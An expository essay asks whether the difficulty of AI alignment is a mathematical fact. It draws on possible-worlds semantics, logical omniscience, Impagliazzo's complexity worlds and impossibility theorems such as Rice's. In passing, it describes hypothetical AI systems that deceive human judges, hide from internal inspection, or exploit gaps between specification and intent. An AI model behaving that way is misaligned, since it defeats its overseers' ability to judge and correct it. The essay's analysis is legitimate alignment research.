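# Alignment difficulty as a mathematical fact and the impossible worlds it rules out

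## Possible worlds, credences and mathematical facts

AI alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably do what its designers or users intend. Researchers disagree about how hard the task is, and often describe the disagreement in terms of worlds. In an "easy world", laboratories' current methods, or modest extensions of them, keep even very capable systems doing what people want. In a "hard world", those methods fail and no practical alternative replaces them. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone unsure whether the real world is easy or hard might assign a credence of 0.6 to an easy world and 0.4 to a hard one, and choose research projects accordingly.

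This split has a problem if the difficulty of alignment is a mathematical fact. A trained AI system is the output of a computation, and perhaps mathematics alone determines what such computations can produce and with what resources, whether or not anybody has worked it out. In that case the difficulty could not have been different, just as 91 could not have been prime (it is 7 times 13). If alignment is easy, the hard world that got 40% contradicts mathematics and could never have existed, and the same is true of the easy world and its 60% if alignment is hard. Either way, the person has assigned a large share of their belief to an impossible world, and they cannot yet tell which of the two it is.

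### Easy worlds and hard worlds

For this puzzle, alignment difficulty means the minimum resources (computation, data or labour) that any method needs to produce a useful system that meets a stated standard of alignment. The system must be useful because one that does nothing is trivially safe. The method that needs the fewest resources sets the difficulty, even if nobody has discovered it. A world is easy when this minimum is low relative to the resources available, and hard when it is high.

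How much work alignment requires is a separate question from what resources are available to do it. Arbital's *Difficulty of AI alignment*, an entry in an online reference work, lists basic propositions of computer science that would make the problem difficult if they were true, and it grades "difficult" from mild to severe. At the mild end, the problem has a straightforward solution that somebody must still carry out. In a worse case, the solution takes substantial extra time, which gives a lead to any careless rival who skips the work. In a still worse case, no realistic amount of effort solves the problem, so designers have to find a way around it. The existence of careless rivals and the size of a laboratory's budget are not matters of computer science. Someone's 40% credence is puzzling only to the extent that it reflects uncertainty about how much work alignment requires. Uncertainty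 about rivals and budgets raises no puzzle, since worlds with richer and poorer laboratories are all possible.

Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) sorts the candidate worlds by the technique that would suffice to align AI powerful enough to transform society. It expands on a thread by Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic, who described a spectrum of difficulty from very easy to impossible. Olah's markers along it included building a working steam engine and solving P versus NP, the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

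| Level | What suffices | What the world is like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing special ("alignment by default") | Systems follow the common-sense meaning of their instructions or rewards |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer the training | Diligent human guidance covers the edge cases |
| 3 | Constitutional AI, in which an AI simulates further human feedback | Human ratings alone are too thin a signal |
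| 4 | Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people supervise work they could not judge unaided | Systems learn to deceive human judges, but better-than-human judging cures this |
| 5 | Scalable oversight with AI research assistants | Aligned AIs have to improve the oversight methods themselves |
| 6 | Oversight that also inspects a system's internal processes | Deception survives even perfect feedback on behaviour |
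| 7 | Experiments on contained but potentially catastrophic systems | Systems hide from internal inspection too |
| 8 | Theory worked out in advance | Capabilities jump so suddenly that experiments are useless or unsafe |
| 9 | A new paradigm in place of deep learning | No change to deep learning systems makes them alignable |
| 10 | Nothing | Aligning a superintelligent system is impossible in principle |

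The scale ranks the levels but doesn't measure the distances between them, though Martin suspects large jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8. A 2024 follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, gives four sample distributions of credence over the levels. The first, which it links to the stated views of many AI laboratories, peaks at the low levels and leaves a little probability for the extreme ones. The second is more even. The third, typical of people who want AI development to pause, puts most of its weight on "extremely difficult or impossible", and the fourth has two separate peaks. The distributions lead to different advice. Under the first, it makes sense to deal with the likely, easy problems before the others. Under the third, improving training from human feedback plausibly does net harm, because it makes systems more capable while hiding their faults.

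Level 10 raises the puzzle even for a reader who doubts that mathematics determines anything about the other nine levels. If "impossible in principle" means mathematically impossible, then the claim that alignment is impossible in principle is true in every possible world or in none. Someone who puts 5% on level 10 and 95% on levels 1 to 9 has therefore given credence to something that could not be true, which is the 95% if alignment is impossible in principle and the 5% if it isn't.

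### Four ways to rule something out

A possible world is a complete and consistent way things could be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009, since revised) gives as examples that Hillary Clinton could have won the 2016 election and that Fermat's Last Theorem could have remained unproved. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. In some possible worlds Wiles became a lawyer and nobody proved the theorem, but it is still true in those worlds, as it is in every possible world. A world in which the theorem is false would be an impossible world, a way things could not have been.

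People use "impossible" loosely, and at least four separate ideas hide behind the word and its opposite.

A statement is contradictory when logic alone rules it out, as with "the system is aligned and it is not the case that the system is aligned". It is mathematically false when the truths of mathematics rule it out. "91 is prime" is not contradictory by itself, but anyone who adds the axioms of arithmetic can derive a contradiction in a few lines. Mathematical falsehoods usually lead to contradictions in this way, but there are exceptions. The axiom of choice, a principle about selecting one member from each of a collection of sets, is independent of the other standard axioms of set theory, which means that if those axioms are consistent, they remain consistent when either it or its denial is added. Many set theorists nonetheless hold that there is one true universe of sets. If they are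 right, either the axiom or its denial is necessarily false, even though adding it to the other axioms produces no contradiction. The philosopher Hartry Field concluded from examples of this kind that mathematical necessity and logical necessity do not coincide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests instead that false mathematical theories are impossible. Defining a mathematical fact as one that holds in every possible world means accepting the encyclopedia's view. The choice makes little difference to a claim about what a given finite computation will output, because running the computation would settle it.

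Physical impossibility is weaker than mathematical impossibility. The laws of nature forbid a spacecraft to travel faster than light, but a world with different laws contains no contradiction. Everyday impossibility is weaker still. A traveller stuck in Paris traffic at two o'clock who says it is impossible to catch a half-past-two flight means that it is impossible with the transport available. "Nobody can align this system by next year" is normally a claim of this kind, and it implies nothing about mathematics.

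The fourth idea concerns knowledge. A scenario is epistemically possible for a person when nothing they know excludes it. The logician Jaakko Hintikka built a theory of knowledge on this idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Logic* quotes his view that knowledge involves "a dichotomy of the space of all possible scenarios" into those compatible with what one knows and those incompatible with it. The encyclopedia's *Epistemic Logic* explains that in the formal systems that developed from this idea, an agent knows a statement when it is true in all the worlds the agent considers epistemically possible.

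Every contradiction is mathematically false, and everything mathematically false is physically impossible, since nothing in nature can break arithmetic. Epistemic possibility is different because it depends on what a person has ruled out. Someone who sees rain at the window has ruled out a dry afternoon, even though one was possible. People can also fail to rule out something impossible, such as 91 being prime, if they have never tried to factor it. When a researcher says alignment "might be hard", the "might" is nearly always epistemic. The puzzle comes from reading it as a claim that there is a possible world where alignment is hard, to which we can assign a 40% probability.

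### How probability theory requires logical omniscience

Why not let the person have their 40% and move on? The usual theory of credence forbids it, and the derivation is short.

Take the set W of all possible worlds, and let a person spread a total weight of 1 over it, with no negative weights. Represent each sentence A by the set of worlds in which A is true. The person's credence in A, written P(A), is the weight of that set. Suppose for illustration that there are only three worlds, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If A is true in the first world only and B in the first two, then P(A) = 0.5 and P(B) = 0.8. The consequences hold however many worlds there are:

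- A theorem T is true in every world, so its set is W itself and P(T) = 1.
- A mathematical falsehood F is true in no world, so its set is empty and P(F) = 0.
- If A entails B, every world in which A is true is one in which B is true. The weight of B is then the weight of A plus the weight of any worlds where B is true without A, and so P(A) ≤ P(B).
- If A and B entail each other, P(A) = P(B).

Anyone who satisfies these conditions is certain of every mathematical truth, and is at least as sure of each consequence of a belief as of the belief itself. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, and no human being has it.

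The requirement of logical omniscience also arises without talk of worlds. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, starts from the axioms of probability, the first of which assigns every logical truth a probability of 1, and asks whether it was irrational to be less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem before there was a proof. Some doubt was reasonable even after Wiles first presented a proof in public, since that proof contained an error. Dogramaci also describes an argument that leads to omniscience without using probabilities. Many people who find omniscience absurd still feel that a rational person must accept whatever follows from their beliefs by one simple step, such as inferring Q from P together with "if P then Q". But some proof systems use only simple steps and can still derive every consequence in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and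 "some", so a person who never missed a required step would end up omniscient.

Let H be the claim that the difficulty of alignment exceeds some fixed level. If H is a mathematical claim, then P(H) must be 1 or 0, and any credence in between, such as 40%, is wrong whether H is true or false. Evidence can't change P(H) either. A person who learns E updates to the credence P(H and E)/P(E), and if H is impossible, the numerator is 0 for any E, including the results of a decade of experiments on AI systems.

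If alignment is hard as a matter of mathematics, then "alignment is easy" and "91 is prime" are both true in no possible world, so the theory treats them as the same proposition. But a researcher who believes that alignment is easy is plainly not making a mistake about 91. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the account "notoriously too coarse-grained" for this sort of reason.

### A distant digit of pi

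A cleaner example takes AI out of the picture. Consider the digit in the 10³⁰th decimal place of pi. Is it even?

No published computation of pi has come anywhere near that place. A sensible person will answer "50%" and can defend the number, because five of the ten digits are even, even and odd digits turn up about equally often in the computed stretches, and nobody knows of a pattern that would favour either at this place. Nobody has proved that the balance continues forever, so this defence is not a proof. But if the digit is 7, there is no possible world in which it is 8. One of the two answers is therefore impossible, and the theory just derived requires 100% credence in the other.

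Leonard Savage, who did much to establish the theory of personal probability, recognized this difficulty. In a passage quoted by Ian Hacking, he notes that a person who must risk money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. For example, if a ticket pays $10 when the digit is even, someone who cannot compute the digit would pay up to about $5 for it. Under the theory, the ticket is worth either $10 or nothing, and any price in between is a mistake. Savage asked whether the theory could be improved to allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would lead to paradox.

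A ticket that pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads tomorrow is also worth about $5, and a person may feel exactly as unsure about the coin as about the digit. But the coin lands heads in some possible worlds and tails in others, and the 50% can be the weight of the heads worlds. This holds even if physical law fixes how the coin falls once it has left the hand, because the hand could have thrown it differently. A flawless mathematician who has not seen the toss would still give heads a probability of 50%, but would never be at 50% on the digit, because they would know it without observing the outside world.

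*How difficult is AI Alignment?* treats the difficulty of alignment as partly like the coin and partly like the digit, with "both practical and logical uncertainties". Which architecture developers will choose is uncertain in the way the coin is, and the choice may matter a lot, because a training method could be enough for a plain language model but fail for an equally capable system built on reinforcement learning. But once somebody fixes the architecture, the tasks with their environments and desired outcomes, and the training data and feedback, whether the system does as people wish "becomes a matter of logical necessity". Much of the uncertainty is then like uncertainty about the digit. However, a necessary truth about one fully specified system does not settle what the easiest way to build an aligned system is.

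The first question is whether mathematics settles how hard alignment is, or only how hard it is once people have made certain choices. Russell Impagliazzo's five worlds are a precedent from computer science. They are rival pictures of how hard computational problems are, and at most one of them can be possible. The second question is what a credence in an impossible world is. It may simply be an error that a better reasoner would correct to zero, although the person who pays $5 for the ticket on the digit does not seem to be making one. Some philosophers have built formal models that give weight to impossible worlds as well as possible ones.

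## Whether mathematics settles how hard alignment is

The argument that the difficulty of alignment is a mathematical fact has three steps, which come from different sources. No single author makes the whole argument, so this version is a reconstruction.

### The training-run argument

Developers can fix a training run's code, data, order of operations and seed, the number from which a program generates its supposedly random choices. The order of operations matters because computers round their results. If a typical computer adds 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracts 10¹⁶, it returns 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, but if it subtracts before adding the 1, it returns 1. Parallel chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time, so two runs of the same code can produce slightly different systems.

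With all four fixed, the run is a finite series of arithmetical operations. A miniature model might have a single adjustable number w, called a weight, and predict y by multiplying x by w. If w starts at 2 and the only training example is x = 3, y = 9, the model predicts 6. Its squared error is (wx − y)², and the slope of that error with respect to w is 2x(wx − y), which is −18 here. Training moves w a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.01, the new weight is 2 − 0.01 × (−18) = 2.18, and this update gives 2.5 in no possible world. A large model has billions of weights and goes through many updates, but its final weights follow from its starting point in the same way. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* relies on this point when it treats the behaviour of a fully specified system as logically necessary.

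Alignment can be given a formal standard, such as a function that scores outputs and a requirement that the system score at least 0.9 on every input of 1,000 characters. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says its research needs "something to align to", which it describes as a mathematically well-defined function, possibly slow and impractical, that assigns goodness scores to a model's outputs. An alphabet of 100 characters allows 10²⁰⁰⁰ inputs of 1,000 characters, far more than anyone could test. But even if the function is slow, the system's output on each input has a definite score, so whether the system passes is also a truth of arithmetic.

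The last step extends the argument from one system to every method of building one. The difficulty of alignment, as defined earlier, is D, the least effort with which some method produces a useful system that meets the standard. Arbital compares the extra time that alignment may take to the extra time that computer security takes, where making an operating system more secure adds rather more than 5% to development time. If we measure effort by the length of a program and the number of steps it runs, only finitely many programs fall within any limit C. The claim that some method within that limit meets the standard is then equivalent to the claim that at least one program on a finite list passes a finite check, which is true in every possible world or in none.

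This step needs a repair because, if any system meets the standard, "write out these particular weights" could count as a method. That takes almost no effort compared with training, so D would be tiny even though nobody could find the weights without doing the work. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has the same difficulty with single puzzles, since for any puzzle there is a program that just prints the answer. Complexity theorists therefore ask for one algorithm that solves every instance of a problem. Alignment difficulty needs a similar condition. Either a method must work across a range of tasks and data, or the effort counted must include the search for the method. D remains a mathematical quantity under either condition, but somebody has to choose the range or decide how to count the search.

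### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, called each of his five worlds possible in the sense of "not currently known to be false", which is epistemic possibility. The worlds differ in how hard it is to solve problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* uses the example of packing suitcases. You can quickly check whether a friend who packed for you left anything out, but finding an arrangement that fits may take many attempts. P is the class of problems that are easy to solve, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Some of the worlds also depend on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

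Impagliazzo illustrates the worlds with the story of Carl Friedrich Gauss, who as a schoolboy embarrassed his teacher by adding the numbers from 1 to 100 almost instantly. In Impagliazzo's version the teacher, Professor Grouse, wants revenge, so he looks for a problem that Gauss can't solve but whose answer he can later show the class.

| World | What is true there | What Grouse can do | What a proof that we live there would need |
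|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP or nearly so: whatever is easy to check is easy to solve | Nothing, since Gauss can solve any problem whose answer Grouse could show the class | A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem (a problem to which every other problem in NP reduces) |
| Heuristica | Hard cases exist, but they are hard to find, and typical cases are easy | Spend a week finding a problem that Gauss can't solve in a day | A fast method for almost all cases of a suitable problem, and a proof that an NP-complete problem has hard cases |
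| Pessiland | Hard cases are easy to produce, but not together with their solutions | Set problems that defeat Gauss and Grouse alike | A method for reversing any easily computed function, and a proof that some NP problem is hard on average |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but strangers can't agree on a secret in public | Set a hard problem to which he knows the answer | A proof that some function is one-way, and a way to break every scheme for agreeing on secrets in public |
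| Cryptomania | Strangers can agree on a secret over a public channel | Arrange in open conversation that every pupil except Gauss can solve the problem | A proof that one such scheme is secure |

In the Quanta Magazine interview *The Researcher Who Explores Computation by Conjuring New Worlds*, Impagliazzo explains Pessiland, the middle world on the list, by distinguishing problems from puzzles. The person who poses a problem may not know the answer, whereas a puzzle is designed with an answer in mind. Pessiland has hard problems but no hard puzzles. It therefore has all the disadvantages of hardness without the main benefit, cryptography, which needs puzzles that legitimate users can solve and eavesdroppers can't.

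Which of these worlds we live in affects machine learning as well as cryptography. In Algorithmica, a computer could take examples of a task from a human expert and find the simplest program that reproduces them. Given enough correct and incorrect English sentences, it could learn to parse English without prior knowledge of grammar, provided that people parse it by some simple procedure.

Impagliazzo leaves several definitions open. He does not specify the type of computer or say whether an algorithm is feasible if its running time grows as the hundredth power of the input's size. He also ignores the possibility that algorithms are fast for some input sizes and slow for others, which would move people from world to world as technology advanced. And he assumes that if an algorithm exists, the inhabitants know it. Once someone settles these points, one of the descriptions is true and the others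 are mathematically false.

Nobody knows which of Impagliazzo's worlds is the real one. In 1995 he thought it looked most like Cryptomania, because the RSA encryption scheme seemed secure, but he warned that this confidence rested on a failure to find good factoring methods after more than twenty years of research. According to Quanta Magazine, most cryptographers believe that we live in Minicrypt or Cryptomania. At least one of those two is impossible, so anyone who divides their credence between them gives some to an impossible world, as alignment researchers do when they divide theirs between easy and hard worlds.

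### How a proof removes a world

Mathematicians can rule out a world only by showing that its defining claims contradict each other. Rafael Pass and his student Yanyi Liu have brought them closer to doing this for Pessiland. They studied the problem of computing time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of symbols within a time limit. They proved that one-way functions exist if this problem is hard on average, and that secure cryptography is impossible if it is easy on average.

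Someone could rule out Pessiland by proving that if the Liu–Pass problem is easy on average, so is every problem in NP. Pessiland has no one-way functions, so the Liu–Pass problem must be easy on average there, and every NP problem would then be easy on average too. That would contradict the definition of Pessiland as a world where some NP problem is hard on average. Proving that every NP problem is easy in all cases if the Liu–Pass problem is easy on average would rule out Heuristica as well. Ryan Williams of MIT told Quanta Magazine that he thinks the consensus is that Pessiland can be ruled out, though he does not know how soon. No proof has yet ruled out any of the five worlds, as Impagliazzo acknowledged in his 2024 interview with the magazine.

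Part of the reason is that certain kinds of proof cannot work. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers some type of question in a single step. Many proofs about computation treat programs as sealed boxes, and these proofs stay valid if every program can use the same oracle. Suppose mathematicians construct an oracle that makes all of Minicrypt's defining claims true. A sealed-box proof that Minicrypt is contradictory would also have to hold for computers with this oracle, but it can't, because Minicrypt's claims are true there. So no proof of this type can rule out Minicrypt, and a proof that does must use some feature of real computation that is lost when programs can use the oracle.

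Impagliazzo's working test of whether a world is "possible" was whether an oracle exists for it, a test he called far from definitive. In 1995 he knew of oracles for Algorithmica, Minicrypt and Cryptomania. He knew of none for Heuristica under the strictest definition, but he did know of one for a version in which the fast algorithm sometimes gives wrong answers. An oracle does not show that a world could have been real. Minicrypt with an oracle is consistent, but computers have no oracle, and Minicrypt without one may still be contradictory.

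### Worlds proposed for agents and for alignment

The alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy borrowed Impagliazzo's format to ask whether there is a mathematical theory of how rational agents behave, alone and with each other. In one possible world, Nihiland, there is no coherent theory even of a single agent, and it is unclear whether the alignment problem is well posed. Kosoy thinks this world is unlikely and includes it for completeness. In another, Discordia, there is a theory of single agents but not of how several agents interact, so even very sophisticated agents would probably often end up in conflicts that make them all worse off. There might also be no principled way to align a system with more than one user.

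Her other three worlds have a theory of many agents. In Linguistica, agents divide into types, and the theory gives strong guarantees of cooperation only between agents of the same type, so an AI's designers would have to specify or learn the human type. In Economica, one theory covers all agents, but some of its principles make sense only when several agents are present. In Harmonia, the principles for a single agent are enough, and any sufficiently rational agents get strong guarantees when they meet.

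Whether such a theory exists seems to be a mathematical question, and if it is, at most one of Kosoy's worlds is possible. But nobody has defined "coherent theory" precisely enough for a theorem to rule out one of them. Kosoy describes cases on the border between Linguistica and Economica, where agents of different types get weaker but still useful guarantees.

Geoffrey Irving proposed two possible worlds for alignment in an October 2025 talk, when he was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Edmund Lau and colleagues wrote them up in *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* (2026). In Adversaria, alignment is a security problem. Training and deployment produce capable systems that find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant, so a solution has to withstand the worst case, and a partial solution is dangerous because it creates false confidence.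 In Basinland, alignment is hard but nothing is working against the designers. Training has "basins of attraction", regions of behaviour towards which it pulls a system once the system is nearby. If developers can get a system close to a good basin, automated methods and other AIs can move it the rest of the way, and several partial solutions can add up to a complete one.

Irving's worlds differ from Impagliazzo's because "how we train and deploy AIs may determine" which one we are in, according to the write-up's summary. Whether P equals NP doesn't depend on what people do. In an August 2026 interview with the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, Irving added a worse possibility, in which the training algorithm has no good equilibrium and enough training makes almost every system behave badly. He thinks either story could be true, and hopes people can "arrange to be in" a world with a good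 basin. If which world we are in depends on human choices, it is contingent, and anyone who treats alignment difficulty as a mathematical fact has to explain how much those choices can change.

### What mathematics leaves open

The choice of training method is less of a problem than it looks, because difficulty is the least effort that any method requires. Suppose that, with the existing data, one method takes 10 units of effort and another takes 1,000. The difficulty is 10 even if every laboratory uses the second method, or uses a third that never works. If one practical algorithm has a good basin and another doesn't, then Irving's "arranging" consists of picking the right one. It can be a mathematical fact that the right one is available, even though it is contingent whether anyone picks it.

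The same reasoning applies to discovery. Lau and colleagues cite public-key cryptography as a case where a few ideas made a seemingly impossible task easy, and they hope for something similar in alignment. Since undiscovered methods also count towards difficulty, such an idea would show that alignment had been easy all along, rather than make it easier. But if the effort a method requires includes the work of finding it, difficulty can change, because that work depends on what people already know.

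Other inputs to the argument are contingent even if we fix the method as the one that needs the fewest resources. The standard for alignment is contingent. If alignment means doing what humans want, Lau and colleagues ask which humans, on what topics, and what "want" means. A society with different wants would have a different standard, and so a different number D. The data depend on what people have written and recorded, and the line between easy and hard depends on hardware and budgets. Even the output of a real training run is contingent in a small way, because a stray particle can flip a bit in a chip's memory and leave the laboratory with a different system from the one the arithmetic would produce.

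The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved for supervised learning in 1996, shows why an account of how hard alignment is can't leave out data. According to the theorem, all learners perform equally well on unseen cases when we average over every possible target function, the rule a learner is trying to learn. For example, suppose there are three inputs, and the target labels each of them 0 or 1, which gives 2³ = 8 possible targets. The learner sees the correct labels of two inputs and predicts the third. Whatever labels it sees, exactly two targets fit them, one with a 0 for the last input and one with a 1. Any prediction is right for one of these targets and wrong for the other, so over all eight targets every learner is right half the time, even one that always predicts the reverse of whatever pattern it finds. If the learner has seen k of n inputs, 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ targets still fit, and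 half of them label any given unseen input 0 and half label it 1.

For alignment, the label 1 can mean that a response is acceptable. People can check a system's behaviour on its training inputs, but good behaviour there doesn't guarantee good behaviour on other inputs unless the learner generalizes the way people want. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving gives the example of Sparrow, a chatbot his team at DeepMind trained in about 2022. Sparrow learned to avoid racist statements when it answered factual questions, but when the team also trained it on poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. This is one anecdote about an old model, and Irving accepts that more capable models generalize better. He still expects something to change when systems become superhuman, because none of the existing data come from superhuman systems. He says he and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, disagreed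 about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019, when Amodei argued that a model trained on good behaviour would generalize to good behaviour as it grew.

The theorem shows that facts about a learner alone can't establish that alignment is easy, because success also depends on the target and on the examples people supply. It does not show that alignment is hard, because it gives every target equal weight. The targets people care about have patterns, and there is evidence that neural networks prefer simple patterns.

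### Separating the mathematical part from the contingent part

Both sides can accept the formula difficulty = f(m, c), where m stands for the relevant mathematical truths, including what every possible method does with every possible dataset. The contingent circumstances, such as the data, the standard and the hardware, are represented by c. The value of m is the same in every possible world, while c varies. Someone who doesn't know the value of m is uncertain about both m and c.

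Suppose that m could be either m1, under which training generalizes well when the data are rich, or m2, under which it never generalizes well enough. Suppose also that alignment is easy if and only if m1 is true and the data are rich. If a researcher has a credence of 0.6 in m1 and 0.7 in rich data, and treats the two as independent, her credence that alignment is easy is 0.42.

| | Rich data (0.7) | Poor data (0.3) |
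|---|---|---|
| m1 (0.6) | Easy: 0.42 | Hard: 0.18 |
| m2 (0.4) | Hard: 0.28 | Hard: 0.12 |

Her credence that alignment is hard is 0.18 + 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.58. If m1 is true, 0.18 of this is on a possible world, where the data are poor, and the other 0.40 is on impossible worlds. If m2 is true, the whole top row is impossible, including one of the hard worlds and the only easy one. The division between possible and impossible worlds therefore differs from the division between easy and hard ones, and the 58% total doesn't show how much of her credence is on hard worlds that are possible.

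The split also affects what she can learn. If she finds out that the data are rich, her credence in a hard world falls to 0.40, because m2 might still be true. If she instead sees a proof of m1, it falls to 0.30, because the data might still be poor. A flawless mathematician with the same evidence about the data would already be at 0.30 if m1 is true, or at 1 if m2 is true. The researcher's 0.6 credence in m1 is an example of what the Alignment Forum's entry on *Logical Uncertainty* calls "probabilistic uncertainty about the implications of beliefs", which the entry suggests thinking of as uncertainty about computations.

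An essay called *Quantum Immortality* makes a related division. It imagines a person who expects AI to be disastrous and sees two ways to survive: the person may be wrong about the danger, or humanity may be extremely lucky. The essay assumes that quantum luck influences only the second, comparing whether AI is dangerous to a digit of pi, which luck cannot change. But whether the person is wrong about the danger depends on more than m. The text that people had written by 2026, for example, can no longer change, yet it isn't a mathematical fact, because people could have written something else.

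Defenders of the mathematical view can answer the point about contingency by building the contingent facts into the question. Whether the number of chairs in this room is prime is contingent, because somebody could bring in another chair. But if there are 91 chairs, we can ask instead whether 91 is prime, and that question has a necessary answer. Similarly, the answer to "How hard is alignment?" is contingent, but mathematics fixes the answer to "How hard is it to meet this standard, with this dataset, on machines of this kind?", even in worlds where the dataset doesn't exist. The only contingent matter left is which of these precise questions people face, and they can find out a good deal about that by looking.

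The reply is correct, but it makes the thesis much weaker than it first appeared, because every question about a finite computation becomes mathematical once it is specified in enough detail. A theorem about one dataset and one standard may not hold for next year's. The mathematical view matters in practice to the extent that f gives roughly the same answer for all the circumstances people could realistically bring about. In the example, it does so under m2 but not under m1, where better data change the answer.

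The strongest claim of this kind is that alignment fails whatever c is. Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that alignment rests on "a fundamental logical contradiction". According to Yao, we use machine learning because we can't list all the rules of safe behaviour, but making it safe requires examples that only such a list could generate. The second premise is doubtful, because people can often recognize good and bad cases without a list of rules. Fluent speakers can judge whether a sentence is grammatical although few could write down the grammar, and the learner in Algorithmica would need only such judgements. Yao also claims that the set of safe policies has measure zero, which means roughly that a policy picked at random would have no chance of being safe. But a set of measure zero can still have members that are easy to find, as the set of fractions does among the real numbers.

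The formula leaves two disagreements unresolved. The first is whether any formal standard captures what people want. If none does, the training-run argument is still valid for each test that somebody writes down, but it does not apply to alignment in the sense people care about. The second is how much of m anyone will ever know. A mathematical fact can remain unknown, and Irving told 80,000 Hours that nobody can currently prove, even in a toy setting, that a method of scalable oversight would work reliably for superintelligent systems. Someone who fully accepts the training-run argument can therefore still learn more about alignment from experiments than from theorems.

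### Difficulty claims that the axioms do not settle

Some claims about difficulty are independent of the standard axioms of set theory, meaning that the axioms neither prove nor refute them. Shai Ben-David and colleagues found one in learning theory in 2019. In their problem, a learner sees a sample of numbers between 0 and 1, drawn from an unknown distribution, and must name a finite set of numbers whose probability is close to the highest any finite set can have. The independent claim is that some learner can do this reliably from a sample of fixed size. Such a learner exists if the continuum hypothesis is true, which is the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Other assumptions that are also consistent with the axioms imply that no such learner exists.

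For those who believe in one true universe of sets, this task is learnable either in every possible world or in none, although the axioms don't settle which. Others hold that there are several equally good universes of sets, so for them the question of how hard the task is has no single answer. The example depends on letting a learner be any function on an infinite set, including functions no computer could compute.

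Claims about programs more clearly have a definite truth value. Nobody has ruled out that P ≠ NP is true but unprovable from the standard axioms. In that case, no proof from those axioms could rule out Algorithmica. Most mathematicians would still call Algorithmica impossible, because they think a statement about what programs do with whole numbers is true or false regardless of what the axioms prove.

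A finite computation could settle any difficulty claim with explicit limits, such as the claim that some program of at most a million characters, running for at most 10²⁶ steps, produces a system that passes a given finite test. Only claims about infinitely many cases can be neither provable nor disprovable from the axioms. Examples are the claim that the resources alignment requires grow no faster than some fixed power of a system's size, and the claim that a system will never misbehave however long it runs.

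## Easy worlds that impossibility theorems exclude

A theorem rules out an easy world only if it contradicts something in the description of that world. "Alignment turns out to be easy" is too vague for any theorem to contradict, but Rice's theorem (1953) contradicts the claim that one program can determine, for every AI system, whether it is aligned.

Brcic and Yampolskiy's *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) sorts about forty theorems and conjectures into five kinds. In each, something limited has to cover something larger than itself.

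| Kind | What falls short | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Finite programs and proofs, compared with the truths they would have to settle | Rice's theorem |
| Indistinguishability | Observations that several different causes could have produced | Inferring people's preferences from their behaviour |
| Induction | Finite experience, compared with the number of rules that fit it | The no-free-lunch theorem |
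| Trade-offs | A single outcome, compared with everything people want from it | Arrow's theorem on voting |
| Intractability | The available time, memory or communication | Learning tasks that no efficient algorithm can carry out |

The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a world where facts about the learner alone guarantee that it generalizes well. The other four kinds of impossibility theorem rule out different easy worlds.

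### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice's theorem concerns properties of a program's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. The theorem doesn't cover properties such as a program's length, which anyone can check.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code, then runs forever if the algorithm predicts it will stop and stops if the algorithm predicts it will run forever. The algorithm would be wrong about this program.

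Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program ever produces a harmful output. For any program A and input w, we can write a program B that ignores its own input, runs A on w without showing the result, and prints something harmful if A stops. B produces a harmful output exactly when A stops on w, so the checker could be used to determine whether A stops. Turing showed that no algorithm can do this for every A and w. A similar construction works for other properties, such as "always gives a useful answer", where B gives useful answers once A has stopped.

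Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the theorem to AI. They assume we already have a judge, a program that accepts or rejects each output given the input. Even then, no algorithm can determine, for an arbitrary AI system, whether the judge would accept all its outputs. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, uses the same reduction and concludes that generality and verified safety are in permanent tension.

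Rice's theorem excludes the easy world where developers can give any program to a universal checker and always get a correct yes or no. None of the techniques on Martin's ten-level scale needs such a checker. The theorem also allows checkers that sometimes answer "unknown", checkers that work only for systems of a certain design, and systems that are aligned although nobody can prove it.

### From every program to one program

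Rice's theorem does not imply that any particular AI system is impossible to check. Every checker fails on some program, but no single program makes every checker fail, because either the checker that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" is right about it. This doesn't show which of the two to believe, but for many programs a proof does. For example, a program that doubles whatever whole number it receives always outputs an even number, and a one-line proof of this covers every input, including those that nobody could ever test.

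Melo and colleagues conclude from the theorem that developers should build systems that are easy to check, instead of building arbitrary systems and trying to check them afterwards. Developers would start with components they have proved to meet the standard, and combine them only by operations that preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems that are guaranteed to meet the standard.

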